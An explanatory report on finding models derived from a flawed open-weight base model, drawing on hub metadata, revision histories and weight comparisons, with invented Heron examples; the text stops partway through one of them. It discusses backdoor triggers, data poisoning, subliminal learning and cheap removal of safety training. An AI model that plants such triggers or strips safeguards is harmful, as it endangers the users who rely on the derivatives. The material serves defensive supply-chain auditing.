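# Finding the declared and undeclared derivatives affected by a flawed base model

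## What has to be found when a base model is flawed

A base model is a trained AI model whose weights other developers use as the starting point for their own models. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces from a given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls a model "open-weight" when anyone can freely download its weights. Developers share such models through model hubs, public sites that store and distribute them. Hugging Face, the largest hub, held about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), which describes a tool that looks for shared ancestry in weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to powerful models, points out that a substantial share of the models on public hubs are modified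 versions of a fairly small number of base releases.

Models built on a flawed base model can inherit its flaw. By the time someone discloses the flaw, other developers may have been building on the base model for months. Its developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody can roll back the copies that people have already downloaded, a warning that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) repeats from an earlier International AI Safety Report. So someone, such as the developer, the hub or a company with models in production, has to work out which other models are affected. They need to check whether each candidate descends from the flawed base and whether it still has the flaw.

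### How developers make one model from another

A derivative is a model made from another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face ecosystem, gave its annotators much the same rule and excluded models that share only another model's architecture or code. There are five common ways to make a derivative.

- A fine-tune is the result of further training on new data. The training shifts many or all of the weights, usually by small amounts.
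- An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only when a user loads it on top of the base. The base's own numbers stay as they were. In LoRA, the best-known method, the adapter holds two thin matrices A and B, and the model computes with W + BA in place of the original weight matrix W.
- A quantized copy holds the same weights at lower numerical precision, for instance about four bits per number instead of sixteen. Every weight moves slightly through rounding, and the model learns nothing new. A model of seven billion weights shrinks from roughly 15 gigabytes to between four and five.
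- A merge combines the weights of two or more models, most simply as a weighted average of the numbers in corresponding positions. *AttnDiff* (2026), a paper on recognising related models, lists a real case: EvoLLM-JP-7B, which has three parents, two of them specialised in mathematics.
- A pruned model is what remains after someone deletes part of a larger one, either single weights or whole blocks. Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, for example, comes from Llama-2-7B.

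Developers stack these steps, so a quantized copy of a merge of two fine-tunes is not unusual. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) treats the whole population of models as a directed graph, in which each model is a point and each transformation of weights is an arrow from parent to child. A model's lineage is everything upstream of it in this graph.

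Distillation is a borderline case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as training a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". The student learns the teacher's behaviour but copies none of its weights, so according to Bin Adil and Aamir, no method that compares weights can detect it. Under the definition used here, the student is not a derivative of its teacher, but some licences define derivatives more broadly. Under Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which cover the Gemma models before Gemma 4, a model is a "Model Derivative" if its maker trained it on Gemma's outputs so that it would perform similarly.

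The two relations can also occur in one model. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill series by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on text generated by DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is therefore a derivative of Llama-3.1-8B, despite its name, and is related to R1 only through the training text. A search by lineage should find it if the flaw is in Llama's weights but would miss it if the flaw is in R1, even though the model may well have picked up R1's flaws from that text.

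Such habits may even pass through text that looks harmless. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) follows a procedure that Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature* the same year. The experimenters instruct a teacher model to love owls, have it write sequences of numbers, filter out anything that hints at owls, and fine-tune a student on the rest. The student, which starts from the same weights as the teacher, sometimes picks up the preference. Researchers dispute how general the effect is, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to one training method. The evidence is a reason to test known students of a flawed teacher, but it is too weak to presume them affected.

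### Five places where a flaw can sit

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for reporting problems with AI, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. This deliberately broad definition covers both a file with malicious code hidden in it and an undesirable pattern in a model's output. These flaws differ greatly in how likely they are to survive when someone makes a derivative.

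**File format and loading code.** A file in pickle, a standard Python format for saving data, can run arbitrary code on the machine of whoever opens it. A repository can also include scripts that run when a user loads the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) followed 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for this and related threats. One of them, a small sentiment classifier called distilbert-student, had 24 fine-tuned children. Only four had moved to safetensors, a format that holds numbers and no executable code. The rest kept the old format, and most of the 24 had never had a security scan, so the number that are dangerous is unknown. A child in the old format may not contain the malicious code, because a developer who loads a model and saves it again writes a new file, and code hidden in the old file isn't necessarily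 copied into it. Converting a model to a safe format, which often happens during quantizing, should remove this kind of flaw entirely. Using an adapter does not remove it, because the user still has to open the base model's file.

Tampering with a model's tokenizer, which cuts text into the units the model processes, can change how the model splits up dangerous strings, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). An architectural backdoor is built into the structure of the model's computation, so retraining the weights does not remove it. Fine-tunes, adapters and most pruned models would normally inherit both flaws. A merged model may take its tokenizer from either parent, so whether it inherits a tokenizer flaw depends on which parent's tokenizer it uses. Moving a model to different software that rebuilds the computation from its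 own standard code could plausibly remove an architectural backdoor.

**Training data.** The complaint may be that the developer trained the base model on private records, or on text it had no right to use. Horwitz and colleagues observe that a descendant implicitly inherits the training data of all its ancestors, and no later step changes that history. Every true derivative is therefore affected if the objection is to the use of the data, but heavy retraining or pruning might reduce the problem if the objection is to what the model can reproduce. Distillation makes the data harder to trace. *Distributional Statistics Restore Training Data Auditability in One-step Distilled Diffusion Models* (2025) found that tests for single training images succeed on a teacher model but do little better than chance on its student, though statistical traces of the data as a whole persist.

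**Learned behaviour** covers biases, false beliefs and hidden triggers (backdoors), which are phrases or patterns that switch on conduct the model otherwise never shows. All of it is in the weights. Quantizing and light fine-tuning will probably leave it there, and merging may dilute it. Work collected in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) indicates that longer training or pruning removes some triggers but not others. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities and rarely alters the abilities themselves, so more fine-tuning can revive an ability that seemed to be gone. If so, a behaviour that has disappeared from one derivative might return in another built from it.

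**Safety training.** Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and derivatives can inherit gaps in that training. A later developer can close a gap with further safety training, but the more common worry is that a derivative will lose safety training its base had. According to the studies that *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reviews, a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars of computing are enough to strip it out. Ordinary fine-tuning for an unrelated task can also damage it. A base model that passed its evaluation can therefore have derivatives that would fail it. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which proposes a patch for such models, notes that an organisation reusing them must decide whether to deploy, block or patch them without knowing the supplier's full recipe.

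### Declared, true and affected

The obvious place to start is the model card, the page that describes a model on a hub. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes an optional field, `base_model`, where an uploader can name the parent or parents, and four labels for the relation: fine-tune, adapter, quantized copy and merge. Pruned models have no label of their own. Nobody verifies what uploaders enter in the field, and by Horwitz and colleagues' count, fewer than 30% of models on the hub have a named parent.

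There are three sets of models to distinguish. The declared set contains every model whose uploader names the flawed base as its parent, rightly or wrongly. The true derivatives are the models whose weights come from that base, directly or through intermediate models. The affected models are those that have the flaw, and an affected derivative is a true derivative that has the flaw.

The sets can differ widely. Suppose a base model called Heron learned from poisoned web pages to write insecure code whenever a request contains a certain phrase, and an investigator looks at eight other models.

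| Model | How its maker produced it | Declared | True derivative | Has the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron-Chat | Light fine-tune of Heron, with credit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Heron-Law | Long fine-tune of Heron, with credit; the extra training erased the trigger | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egret | Fine-tune of a different base that learned from the same poisoned pages; the uploader copied Heron-Chat's card | Yes | No | Yes |
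| Heron-Nano | New model trained from scratch on clean text with Heron's code; the uploader misunderstood the field | Yes | No | No |
| Osprey | Merge of Heron-Chat and an outside model; the uploader credits only the outside model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Law-4bit | Quantized copy of Heron-Law with a blank card | No | Yes | No |
| Finch | Independent model trained on the same poisoned pages | No | No | Yes |
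| Wren | Independent model trained on other text | No | No | No |

Each set has four members, and no set contains another. An investigator who writes to everyone on the declared list reaches Heron-Chat but misses Osprey, the other affected derivative. A perfect test of descent would find Osprey, but half of the models it returned would not have the flaw. A perfect test for the flaw would find all four affected models but would not show where each one got it. The source matters for the repair, because rebuilding on a corrected Heron would help Heron-Chat but not Finch, whose developer has to clean up the training data.

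All of these situations are plausible. Osprey has a likely counterpart in Rio 3.5 Open 397B, which the City of Rio de Janeiro presented in June 2026. AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a developer's blog post, sets out the accusation that the published weights were a direct blend of a Qwen model and one called Nex-N2-Pro, with no initial credit to Nex. As for Finch, Longpre and colleagues describe "universal flaws" that can affect many AI systems at once. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena caution in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) that models that learned from similar data can behave alike even when neither descends from the other.

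### Two errors and who pays for them

An investigator can miss an affected model, or can accuse a model wrongly. The costs fall on different people.

If nobody identifies Osprey, its users and the companies that deploy it bear the risk. They keep trusting the code it writes, and they don't know that a warning about Heron applies to them because they have never heard of Heron. Nikolić and colleagues describe the same error inside a single organisation, where missing a descendant of a problematic model leaves the organisation exposed to continued breaches of its legal or security obligations.

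A false accusation hurts the maker of the accused model first. The accusation can be wrong about the model's descent or about whether it has the flaw. Nikolić and colleagues write that this may lead to an investigation, legal action, or developers needlessly withdrawing a sound model and retraining from a different parent.

In January 2026, the head of a rival company claimed on LinkedIn that Solar Open 100B, from the Korean developer Upstage, derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence was a 96.8% similarity in one small class of weights, the LayerNorm parameters. Upstage was competing in a South Korean government programme that required models built from scratch, and an evaluation that would eliminate one team was due to begin within days. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, the company opened its entire training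 record at a live-streamed public session the day after the claim and argued that those parameters would look alike in almost any two language models. The accuser apologised the day after that and conceded that he had gone public before doing further checks. Upstage could clear its name in three days because it had complete records and the staff to present them, but a lone developer on a hub might have neither.

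Bin Adil and Aamir regard false accusation as the worst failure a lineage tool can have, and they set their thresholds to miss some real derivatives in order to avoid it. That makes sense for a tool whose results are used in public disputes over credit and ownership, but less so for a flaw search, at least in the early stages. A private note asking a developer to check a model does little harm if it is mistaken, while a missed hidden trigger may do a lot. Strict thresholds make sense again once the investigator means to publish a list of names or have a hub take models down.

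The evidence for such a search comes from lineage records on model hubs, revision histories, comparisons of weights, models' answers to queries, direct tests for the flaw, case reports of models outside public hubs, and measures of use.

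## What hub records show about model families

The easiest evidence to collect in a search for derivatives is the information uploaders have entered on the hub. Anyone can read these records, and a short program can search all of them. An investigator can use them to make a first list of declared derivatives, but it is much harder to estimate how much of the whole family that list covers.

### The base_model field

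Hugging Face stores each model's files in a repository, a folder named after the owner and the model, such as HuggingFaceH4/zephyr-7b-beta. The model card, a text file in that folder, can open with a block of structured metadata. The `base_model` field goes in this block. According to Hugging Face's documentation, it holds one repository name or a list of them, and the uploader of a merge should list two or more.

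The hub displays the parent on the child's page and lets visitors filter for all models with a given declared parent. It infers which of the four relations (finetune, adapter, quantized or merge) applies, using a rule that the documentation does not specify. Uploaders can override the result with a second field, `base_model_relation`, so the label on a page may be either the hub's inference or the uploader's statement.

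Some uploaders type the unverified parent entry by hand, while many software libraries add metadata to the card automatically at upload. An automatic entry is less likely to be left out, but it is correct only if the developer's program had the correct name for the starting model. The field identifies the parent's repository but not the revision, which matters if only some revisions have the flaw.

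A developer who releases a corrected model can enter it in the `new_version` field, and the hub then links to it from the old model's page. The documentation mentions no such link on the pages of derivatives, so someone still has to find the derivatives and write to their owners.

### Following the links from parent to child

Filtering by the flawed model returns only the models whose records list it as their base. The record for a quantized copy of a fine-tune usually lists the fine-tune instead, so the search has to proceed one generation at a time.

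1. List every repository known to hold the flawed weights. Include earlier names of the developer's repository and re-uploads by other people, because a child may name any of these.
2. Find all models that name one of these repositories as a parent, in any of the four relations. For a model with several parents, one match is enough.
3. Add each new model to the list, with its relation and upload date. Skip any model that is already there.
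4. Treat the new models as parents and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Stop when a round finds nothing new.

Let C(m) be the set of models whose records list m as a parent, and let F₀ be the set of starting repositories. Each round forms the next set, Fₖ₊₁, by combining C(m) for every m in Fₖ and removing any model already in F₀ through Fₖ. The search ends at the first empty set. Removing known models guarantees that it ends, even if faulty records form a loop. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) included a step to discard entries that list a model as its own parent.

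All this can be done offline. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models then on the hub. The hub's API returns at most 1,000 models at a time, so they paged through the results. Without the text of the model cards, the metadata took up about 500 megabytes, small enough for a laptop. Each fine-tune's metadata include a tag with its parent's name, so sorting the tags by parent gives every model's children at once.

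In one family they describe, IBM's Granite 3.1 language model had 146 recorded descendants. Counting the base, the family spanned five generations. Only 18 of the descendants were direct children, five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies. An investigator who stopped after the first round would have missed the other 128, or 88% of the recorded descendants.

All 128 descend from two of the 18 children, both fine-tunes, and one has far more descendants than the other. Missing entries hide the most models when they are near the top of a tree. If the uploader of the model with more descendants had left the field empty, the search would have missed most of the family, including models whose own records were in order.

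A search is also less likely to reach models further below the base. Suppose, for illustration, that each parent–child link has a correct record with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The search then reaches a model five links below the base with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Laufer and colleagues found some far deeper recorded families, with lineages of nearly 40 generations.

Most branches are short, however. In the graph that Horwitz and colleagues built from hub records, 79% of models belong to a group of siblings that have no children of their own. Families can be very large, though, and the connected group around Mistral-7B, a popular language model, has about 17,500 members. Horwitz and colleagues report that the hub grew by more than 100,000 models a month in 2025, so an investigator should repeat the search for as long as people can download the flawed weights or their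 derivatives.

### How many models name a parent

The most exact count of models with a `base_model` tag comes from *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether models carry the licence documents that their labels imply. Of the 1,922,385 models on the hub as of 8 August 2025, 568,496 (29.6%) had the tag. This fits the earlier estimate by Horwitz and colleagues.

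The 29.6% figure is the share of all models on the hub that have a tag, and that total includes models trained from scratch, which have no parent to name. To know how many derivatives a search through the records would find, an investigator needs the share of true derivatives that have a tag, but nobody knows how many true derivatives there are. If they make up half of all models on the hub, at most 59% of them have a tag, and if they make up 80%, at most 37% do. Both figures are upper limits because some tags are false, and a tag is useful only if every link above it is also on record.

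Other figures on documentation look inconsistent with this one and with each other, mostly because they measure different things in different sets of models.

| Source | Models counted | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jewitt and colleagues | All 1,922,385 on the hub, August 2025 | Has a `base_model` tag | 29.6% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | The same | Names a training dataset | 7.1% |
| Horwitz and colleagues | Over 1.5 million on the hub, 2025 | Names a parent | Under 30% |
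| Horwitz and colleagues | The same | Has no model card | Over 60% in one passage, over 50% in another |
| Laufer and colleagues | All 1.86 million on the hub, 2025 | Has a model card | 67% |
| Jewitt and colleagues | 6,664 models with a known training dataset and users on GitHub | Has a README file, where the card is kept | 82% |
| Ajibode and colleagues | 317,133 language models with a configuration file, January 2025 | Has some text naming a starting model | 93% |

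The figures for model cards conflict most openly. If 67% of models have a card, 33% lack one, but Horwitz and colleagues put the share without a card at 50% or 60%. They cite three earlier papers for the 60% figure, so it may describe an older and smaller hub. None of these figures measures how many models declare a parent, since a card can leave the parent out. The shortest card that Laufer and colleagues found has 11 characters.

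Which models a study includes matters just as much. Laufer and colleagues report that almost all models with recorded relatives have model cards, and that most models without cards have no recorded relatives. A study that starts from recorded families will therefore find cards for almost all of its models. The 6,664 models that Jewitt and colleagues studied are also a selected group, because each has a traceable training dataset and is used by at least one application on the code-sharing site GitHub.

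Ajibode and colleagues reached 93% by also checking the configuration file, where they accepted any text in the relevant field, including names that don't lead to a model. Their sample excluded the 51% of entries that had no task label. The list they started from may also have been cut short, because it had 1,048,575 models, exactly the number of rows an Excel sheet can hold below a header.

Two further studies are hard to compare with the others. According to Laufer and colleagues, *HuggingGraph*, a 2025 supply-chain graph by Rahman, Gao and Ji, has 402,654 nodes, less than a quarter of the number of models in Laufer and colleagues' dataset. A 2025 study by Stalnaker and colleagues, which Jewitt and colleagues call the largest analysis of licensing on the hub, documented inconsistencies between the metadata of datasets and that of the models trained on them. These inconsistencies cast doubt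 on the quality of the records but don't show how many parents are missing.

Model cards also get shorter further down a family. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card is on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase such as "automatically generated". This need not hurt a lineage search, because the software that writes the card may also name the parent. But it means a distant descendant's card will seldom explain what its maker changed, which an investigator would want to know before judging whether the flaw survived.

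### What the records miss or get wrong

The most common problem is a missing tag. In the Heron example from the previous section, a search of the records would miss Osprey and Law-4bit, and nothing on Heron's page would indicate that either exists.

False tags cause the opposite error. The search would return Egret and Heron-Nano, which do not descend from Heron. None of the studies in the table measured how often this happens. Ajibode and colleagues compared the card with the configuration file for models that named a parent in both, and saw no contradictions. This is only weak evidence that false tags are rare, since someone who copies a repository usually copies both files.

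Jewitt and colleagues compared models' licence labels with their files. Of 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences, 95.8% lacked the full licence text, although the hub's policy calls for it. Evidently, an entry can stay on display for years without anyone testing it. A parent tag is therefore a strong lead that a model is a derivative, but it still needs to be checked before anyone publishes the model's name.

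Deleting or renaming a parent model breaks the chain in a different way. A child's record stores the parent's name as plain text. If the parent's owner deletes the repository, the name stays on the child's card but no longer links to a model, and the parent's own entry disappears. If Heron-Chat were deleted, for example, a search starting from Heron would no longer return it and so would not reach its children.

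It is unclear how often this affects parent tags, but Jewitt and colleagues checked a similar field, where uploaders name training datasets. They collected 12,514 different dataset names from model cards and could match only 10,193 to a dataset on the hub. Many entries were incomplete; for instance, some left out the owner's name. Old snapshots of the hub partly make up for deletions. Laufer and colleagues have published theirs, where an investigator can look for links that the live hub no longer shows.

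Another gap is that hub records may not connect sister models, even when the records are entirely correct. Developers often release one model in several sizes, trained separately on much the same data. Laufer and colleagues point out that the hub treats each size as a separate base model, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B are the roots of two unconnected trees. This is correct under the definition of a derivative used here, since neither model's weights came from the other's.

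Whether sisters belong in the search depends on the flaw. If someone tampered with the weights of one released model after training, its sisters are probably safe. If the flaw came from the training data or a shared recipe for safety training, every size may be affected, and the investigator should test each one and search for derivatives of any that fail. The hub also lets users filter models by training dataset, which could in principle connect models trained on the same poisoned data. But only 7.1% of models name a dataset, so such a search would miss most of them.

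### Traces elsewhere in the repository

A model's other files may name its parent even when the uploader left the `base_model` field empty. The most useful is `config.json`, which loading software uses to rebuild the model's structure. It often contains a `_name_or_path` entry, which records where the starting model came from. For the chatbot bigjoedata/rockchatbot, for example, the entry is "microsoft/DialoGPT-small".

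Ajibode and colleagues read this entry first and turned to the card's `base_model` field when it was missing or incomplete. They obtained some text for 93% of their 317,133 language models, but much of it was useless. Developers often load a model from their own disk, and the software then records the local path, such as "/tmp/tmp9vq9eg_x" for one quantized model. After discarding names that did not match a public model in their collection, the researchers had 150,951 parent–child pairs. Since a merge counts once for each parent, fewer than half of the models had a traceable parent.

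The repository name sometimes helps identify the parent when the path does not. The model with the temporary path is called PrunaAI/bigscience-bloomz-560m-bnb-4bit-smashed, which strongly suggests that it is a 4-bit copy of BLOOMZ-560M. The prose in a model card may also mention the parent, but Ajibode and colleagues excluded it because many cards mention unrelated models for comparison. Such false leads are acceptable in the early stages of a search for affected models.

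A model's licence can also hint at its ancestry. A model under Meta's Llama licence probably has a Llama ancestor, but a model labelled MIT may have one too, because uploaders often change the terms. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 parent–child links and found that the child's licence differed from the parent's in 15% of them. The changes tended to be from the custom Llama and Gemma licences to permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT.

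If no record names the base model, the structure described in `config.json` can narrow the search. Ajibode and colleagues found that a derivative keeps on average 98.2% of the entries in its parent's configuration, though sometimes with new values. Fine-tuning and quantizing normally leave the number of layers and their width unchanged, so an investigator can list every model on the hub with the same dimensions as the flawed base. The list will include unrelated models, because many developers use the same popular structures, and it will miss pruned models and others whose dimensions have changed. It is still a sensible way to choose which weights to download and compare.

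Overall similarity between records is a less reliable guide to a model's parentage. Laufer and colleagues scored the metadata overlap between pairs of models and found that siblings resemble each other more than either resembles its parent. This suggests comparing an unknown model with known derivatives of the flawed base instead of with the base itself. However, siblings may resemble each other partly because they share a parent tag, which an undeclared derivative lacks.

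### Predicting the missing fields

Some researchers try to predict what is missing from the records. Horwitz and colleagues labelled each model by a vote among its siblings, so if most of a model's children are quantized copies, an unlabelled child is probably one too. In their test, this gave the right relation for 80% of models. The method requires a known parent, so it doesn't work for a model whose lineage is missing altogether.

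Ajibode and colleagues published a more elaborate method, which they call semantic fingerprinting, in June 2026. It differs from the fingerprinting of weights and behaviour discussed in later sections. The program records which entries appear in a model's configuration file, ignoring their values, and which tags appear on its page. It removes words that would reveal the answer, such as "finetune", and turns the rest into 408 numerical features. A classifier built from many small decision trees then predicts five fields. The researchers trained it on 298,527 models and tested it on 16,579 others.

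| Field | Accuracy | Sibling vote, where it gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Type of architecture | 97.7% | 98.2% |
| Software library | 94.5% | 95.0% |
| Task | 91.3% | 82.1% |
| How the maker derived the model | 83.2% | 68.0% |
| Licence | 74.2% | 65.3% |

The sibling vote in this comparison is the researchers' own version of the method by Horwitz and colleagues, and it produced no result for about 17% of the models. The new method produces a result for every model that has a configuration file. The new method's advantage is largest for the field that matters most here, which records how the maker derived the model. Looking at a model's relatives works just as well for the architecture type and the library, which seldom change between parent and child.

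The 83.2% score shows how well the classifier reproduces labels based on keywords. Ajibode and colleagues generated the test's correct answers by searching configuration files, tags and model names, rather than taking them from the models' makers or from a human reading each case. They treated "4bit" or "gptq" as a sign of quantizing and "lora" as a sign of an adapter. The test models also had complete records in all five fields, so they were better documented than the models for which anybody would need the method. Accuracy could well be lower on a neglected repository.

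The researchers then applied the classifier to 167,089 models that had no label for how their makers derived them. The number of lineage chains with every step labelled roughly quadrupled, from 31,795 to 131,788. The 75.9% expansion reported in the paper's abstract is the share of the new total that the predictions contributed. Fine-tuning was the step uploaders most often left unlabelled, and chains consisting only of fine-tuning grew from 39% to 57% of the total.

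The classifier only labelled the steps between models that configuration files and cards had already linked, so it added no parents to the graph. Its labels can help people searching for a flaw set priorities among the derivatives already on their list. If the flaw is a learned behaviour, quantizing will probably leave it in place, so the owners of quantized copies should be told first.

For many quantized copies, even that prediction is unnecessary, because the configuration file records the quantization. Ajibode and colleagues examined 2,981 cases in which a child model had gained the tag for GPTQ, a common quantizing method. In 2,955 of them, the child's configuration had also gained an entry for the number of bits. An investigator can read that entry without a classifier, and has more reason to trust it than a label that is wrong about one time in six.

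## Which revision of the base model was used

A `base_model` entry names a repository but not a revision, and the files in a repository can change after release. A developer may upload retrained weights, repair the tokenizer or replace a loading script under the same model name. If one of these changes introduced or removed the flaw, only some revisions have it. One fine-tune may therefore have started from flawed files while another with the same declared parent did not.

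A downloaded copy of the weights does not change. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that open weights make stable versions possible but don't guarantee them, since a developer can still update or withdraw the public copy. A flawed revision also stays in use after a fix if users don't adopt the update, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the developer cannot guarantee they will.

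### Branches, tags, commits and file hashes

Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version-control system that records each saved set of changes as a commit. The four common ways to refer to a version differ in how exact they are.

- A branch is a movable name for a line of work. The default branch is `main`, and it moves forward whenever someone saves a change there.
- A tag is a label, such as v1.0, that a developer attaches to one commit to mark a release. It normally stays put, but the owner can move it to a different commit.
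- A commit hash is a string of 40 hexadecimal characters that identifies one saved state of all the files in the repository.
- A file hash, such as a SHA-256 value, is a number computed from the contents of a single file. Identical files have the same hash wherever they are.

A new commit does not always change a model's weights. Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* shows two commits of a small model called EsperBERTo-small that have different README files but point to the same 321-megabyte weight file, so a flaw in the weights would affect both. An investigator can therefore group a base model's commits by the hash of the flawed file, which is the weight file for a backdoor and the script for malicious loading code.

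Different hashes are weaker evidence than matching ones, because converting a pickle file to safetensors changes the file's bytes, and so its hash, even if every weight stays the same.

### What the software loads by default

A program that downloads a model can specify a revision. If it doesn't, Hugging Face's library fetches the latest version on `main`. The same line of code can therefore load different weights in April and May, and the code alone won't show which were used.

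According to an answer in the Hugging Face forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the Transformers library looks up the exact commit early on and uses it mainly to find files already on the machine. If a file isn't there, one common download path requests it using the original revision name again, so a model could end up with files from two revisions if `main` moves between requests. Another function, `snapshot_download`, uses one commit for the whole download.

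Developers can avoid all this by pinning the revision, which means writing its full commit hash into their code. Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for security problems, has a check called *B615* that flags any Hugging Face download without a revision. It also flags branch names and tags, because an attacker could put malicious files behind an existing name. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of poor practices in software built on language models, includes unpinned versions because developers then can't connect a past run to a stable build of the model.

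Pinning seems to be rare. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) examined 401 open-source applications, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub, as they stood in February 2024. Only 47 (12%) specified a model version, by tag or commit. The sample was finished applications, not fine-tuning scripts, so it is only a rough guide to what makers of derivatives do.

### How often files change under the same name

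Three studies of repository histories give some idea of how much changes after release. Their data all predate 2025, and the hub is now several times larger, so their figures are better treated as historical than current.

Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models as of March 2024, of which 3,471 (6.64%) had a version number in the name. They found 148 naming patterns in a sample of 384 names. Across all the models, they counted 524,419 changes to weight files, or about ten per model.

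The paper's abstract gives 40.87% as the share of weight-file changes that neither version names nor documentation reflect, but its results give the same figure as the share of weight-file changes among all 1,282,874 file changes. By the paper's own count, the share of unannounced weight changes would be far higher, because the 3,471 version names equal only 0.66% of the weight-file changes. That comparison is also rough, since developers often split a large model's weights over several files, so one new release can count as several changes. The figures show that a model's name seldom identifies its weights, but they don't show how many distinct versions there were.

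Ajibode and colleagues also observed that many developers open a new repository for each version instead of updating the old one. In those cases, an investigator can identify both the model and its version from the parent's name.

Tags were even rarer than version numbers. *How do Machine Learning Models Change?* (Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200,000 commits from 50,000 models, using data from November 2023. Of the roughly 380,000 models then on the hub, just over 550 had tagged releases, about one in 700. Some of those tags, such as "global_step200", marked a point in training rather than a release. For almost every model, the only record of its versions was the commit history, and commit titles can be uninformative. For example, a commit that added several configuration settings to the language model MPT-7B is titled "Upload folder using huggingface_hub".

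Dates from other sites can also mislead. Many developers keep their training code on GitHub and publish the weights on Hugging Face. *On the synchronization between Hugging Face pre-trained language models* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2025) compared the two sites for 904 models in 325 families, using commits collected in October 2024. Changes on GitHub appeared on Hugging Face after an average of 15.82 days. That average is based on when similar activity occurred on both sites, not on individual fixes, some of which may never have reached Hugging Face. An Indonesian language model's Hugging Face repository was inactive for three months in 2020 while its developer made numerous updates on GitHub, only a few of which later appeared on Hugging Face. An investigator who reads on GitHub that a developer fixed a flaw on 1 June should still check when the weight file on Hugging Face changed.

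### Narrowing down an unrecorded revision

The investigator starts with the base model's commit history, groups the commits by file hash, and tests which groups have the flaw. They then rule out groups until the remaining ones are all flawed or all sound, so they don't always need to find the exact commit.

A derivative's upload date rules out any revision of the base model released after it, unless the derivative's maker had early access. It doesn't set an earliest date, because the maker may have downloaded the base months before. File formats can rule out earlier revisions. At one revision of its repository, Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3* stated that the weights existed only in the company's own format. Anyone who loaded that model from the official repository with the standard Transformers loader must have used a later revision, unless they converted the files themselves.

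The download cache on the derivative maker's machine may show which revision they used, because Hugging Face's library keeps the files it downloads. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a `snapshots` directory with a folder for each downloaded revision, named after its commit hash. A separate text file records the commit that `main` pointed to at the latest download, which may be newer than the one used in training. The folder names are therefore better evidence, though if there are several, any of them could be the revision used. Only the maker can check the cache, and the evidence is gone if they cleared it or trained on a rented machine.

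**Adapter files.** An adapter's configuration file names its base model and has a `revision` field, but the field can be empty. For example, an *adapter config* for SmolLM-135M-Instruct, a small chat model, gives the base's repository and has `null` as the revision. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the loader uses the repository name to fetch the base before adding the adapter. If no revision is specified, it normally fetches the current `main`. Whether the combined model has a flaw in the base's weights then depends on the revision each user loads, not the one the adapter's maker trained with.

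**Differences in weights.** If the investigator can download every candidate revision, they can measure which one is closest to the derivative. Let R be the weights of the revision the maker started from, S those of another revision, and δ the change the maker introduced, so that the derivative is D = R + δ. Write ‖X‖² for the sum of the squares of all the numbers in X. Then

‖D − R‖² = ‖δ‖²

‖D − S‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖R − S‖² + 2δ·(R − S)

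The last term, a sum of products over corresponding weights, is close to zero if the maker's changes are unrelated to the difference between the two revisions. The squared distance to R is then smaller than the squared distance to S by about ‖R − S‖², even if the maker changed the weights much more than the base's developer did. The method picks S by mistake only if the maker's training moved the weights more than halfway from R towards S, which could happen if the maker trained on much the same data as the developer used for the update. The method can't distinguish revisions with identical weights, and a merged model is harder to trace because it has more than one parent.

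### An example with three revisions

Suppose that Heron, the invented base model from the first section, has had three sets of weights in the same repository. The April weights came from further training on recent web pages, some of them poisoned, and the developer replaced those weights in June.

| Date on `main` | Weights | Has the hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2026 | First release | No |
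| 14 April 2026 | Further training on recent web pages | Yes |
| 2 June 2026 | Corrected version | No |

A fine-tune called Plover appeared on 20 May with Heron declared as its parent. The date rules out the June weights, so Plover could have come from the April weights or the earlier ones. `main` had pointed to the April weights for five weeks, but the maker could have downloaded Heron in March, and their cache has folders for both revisions.

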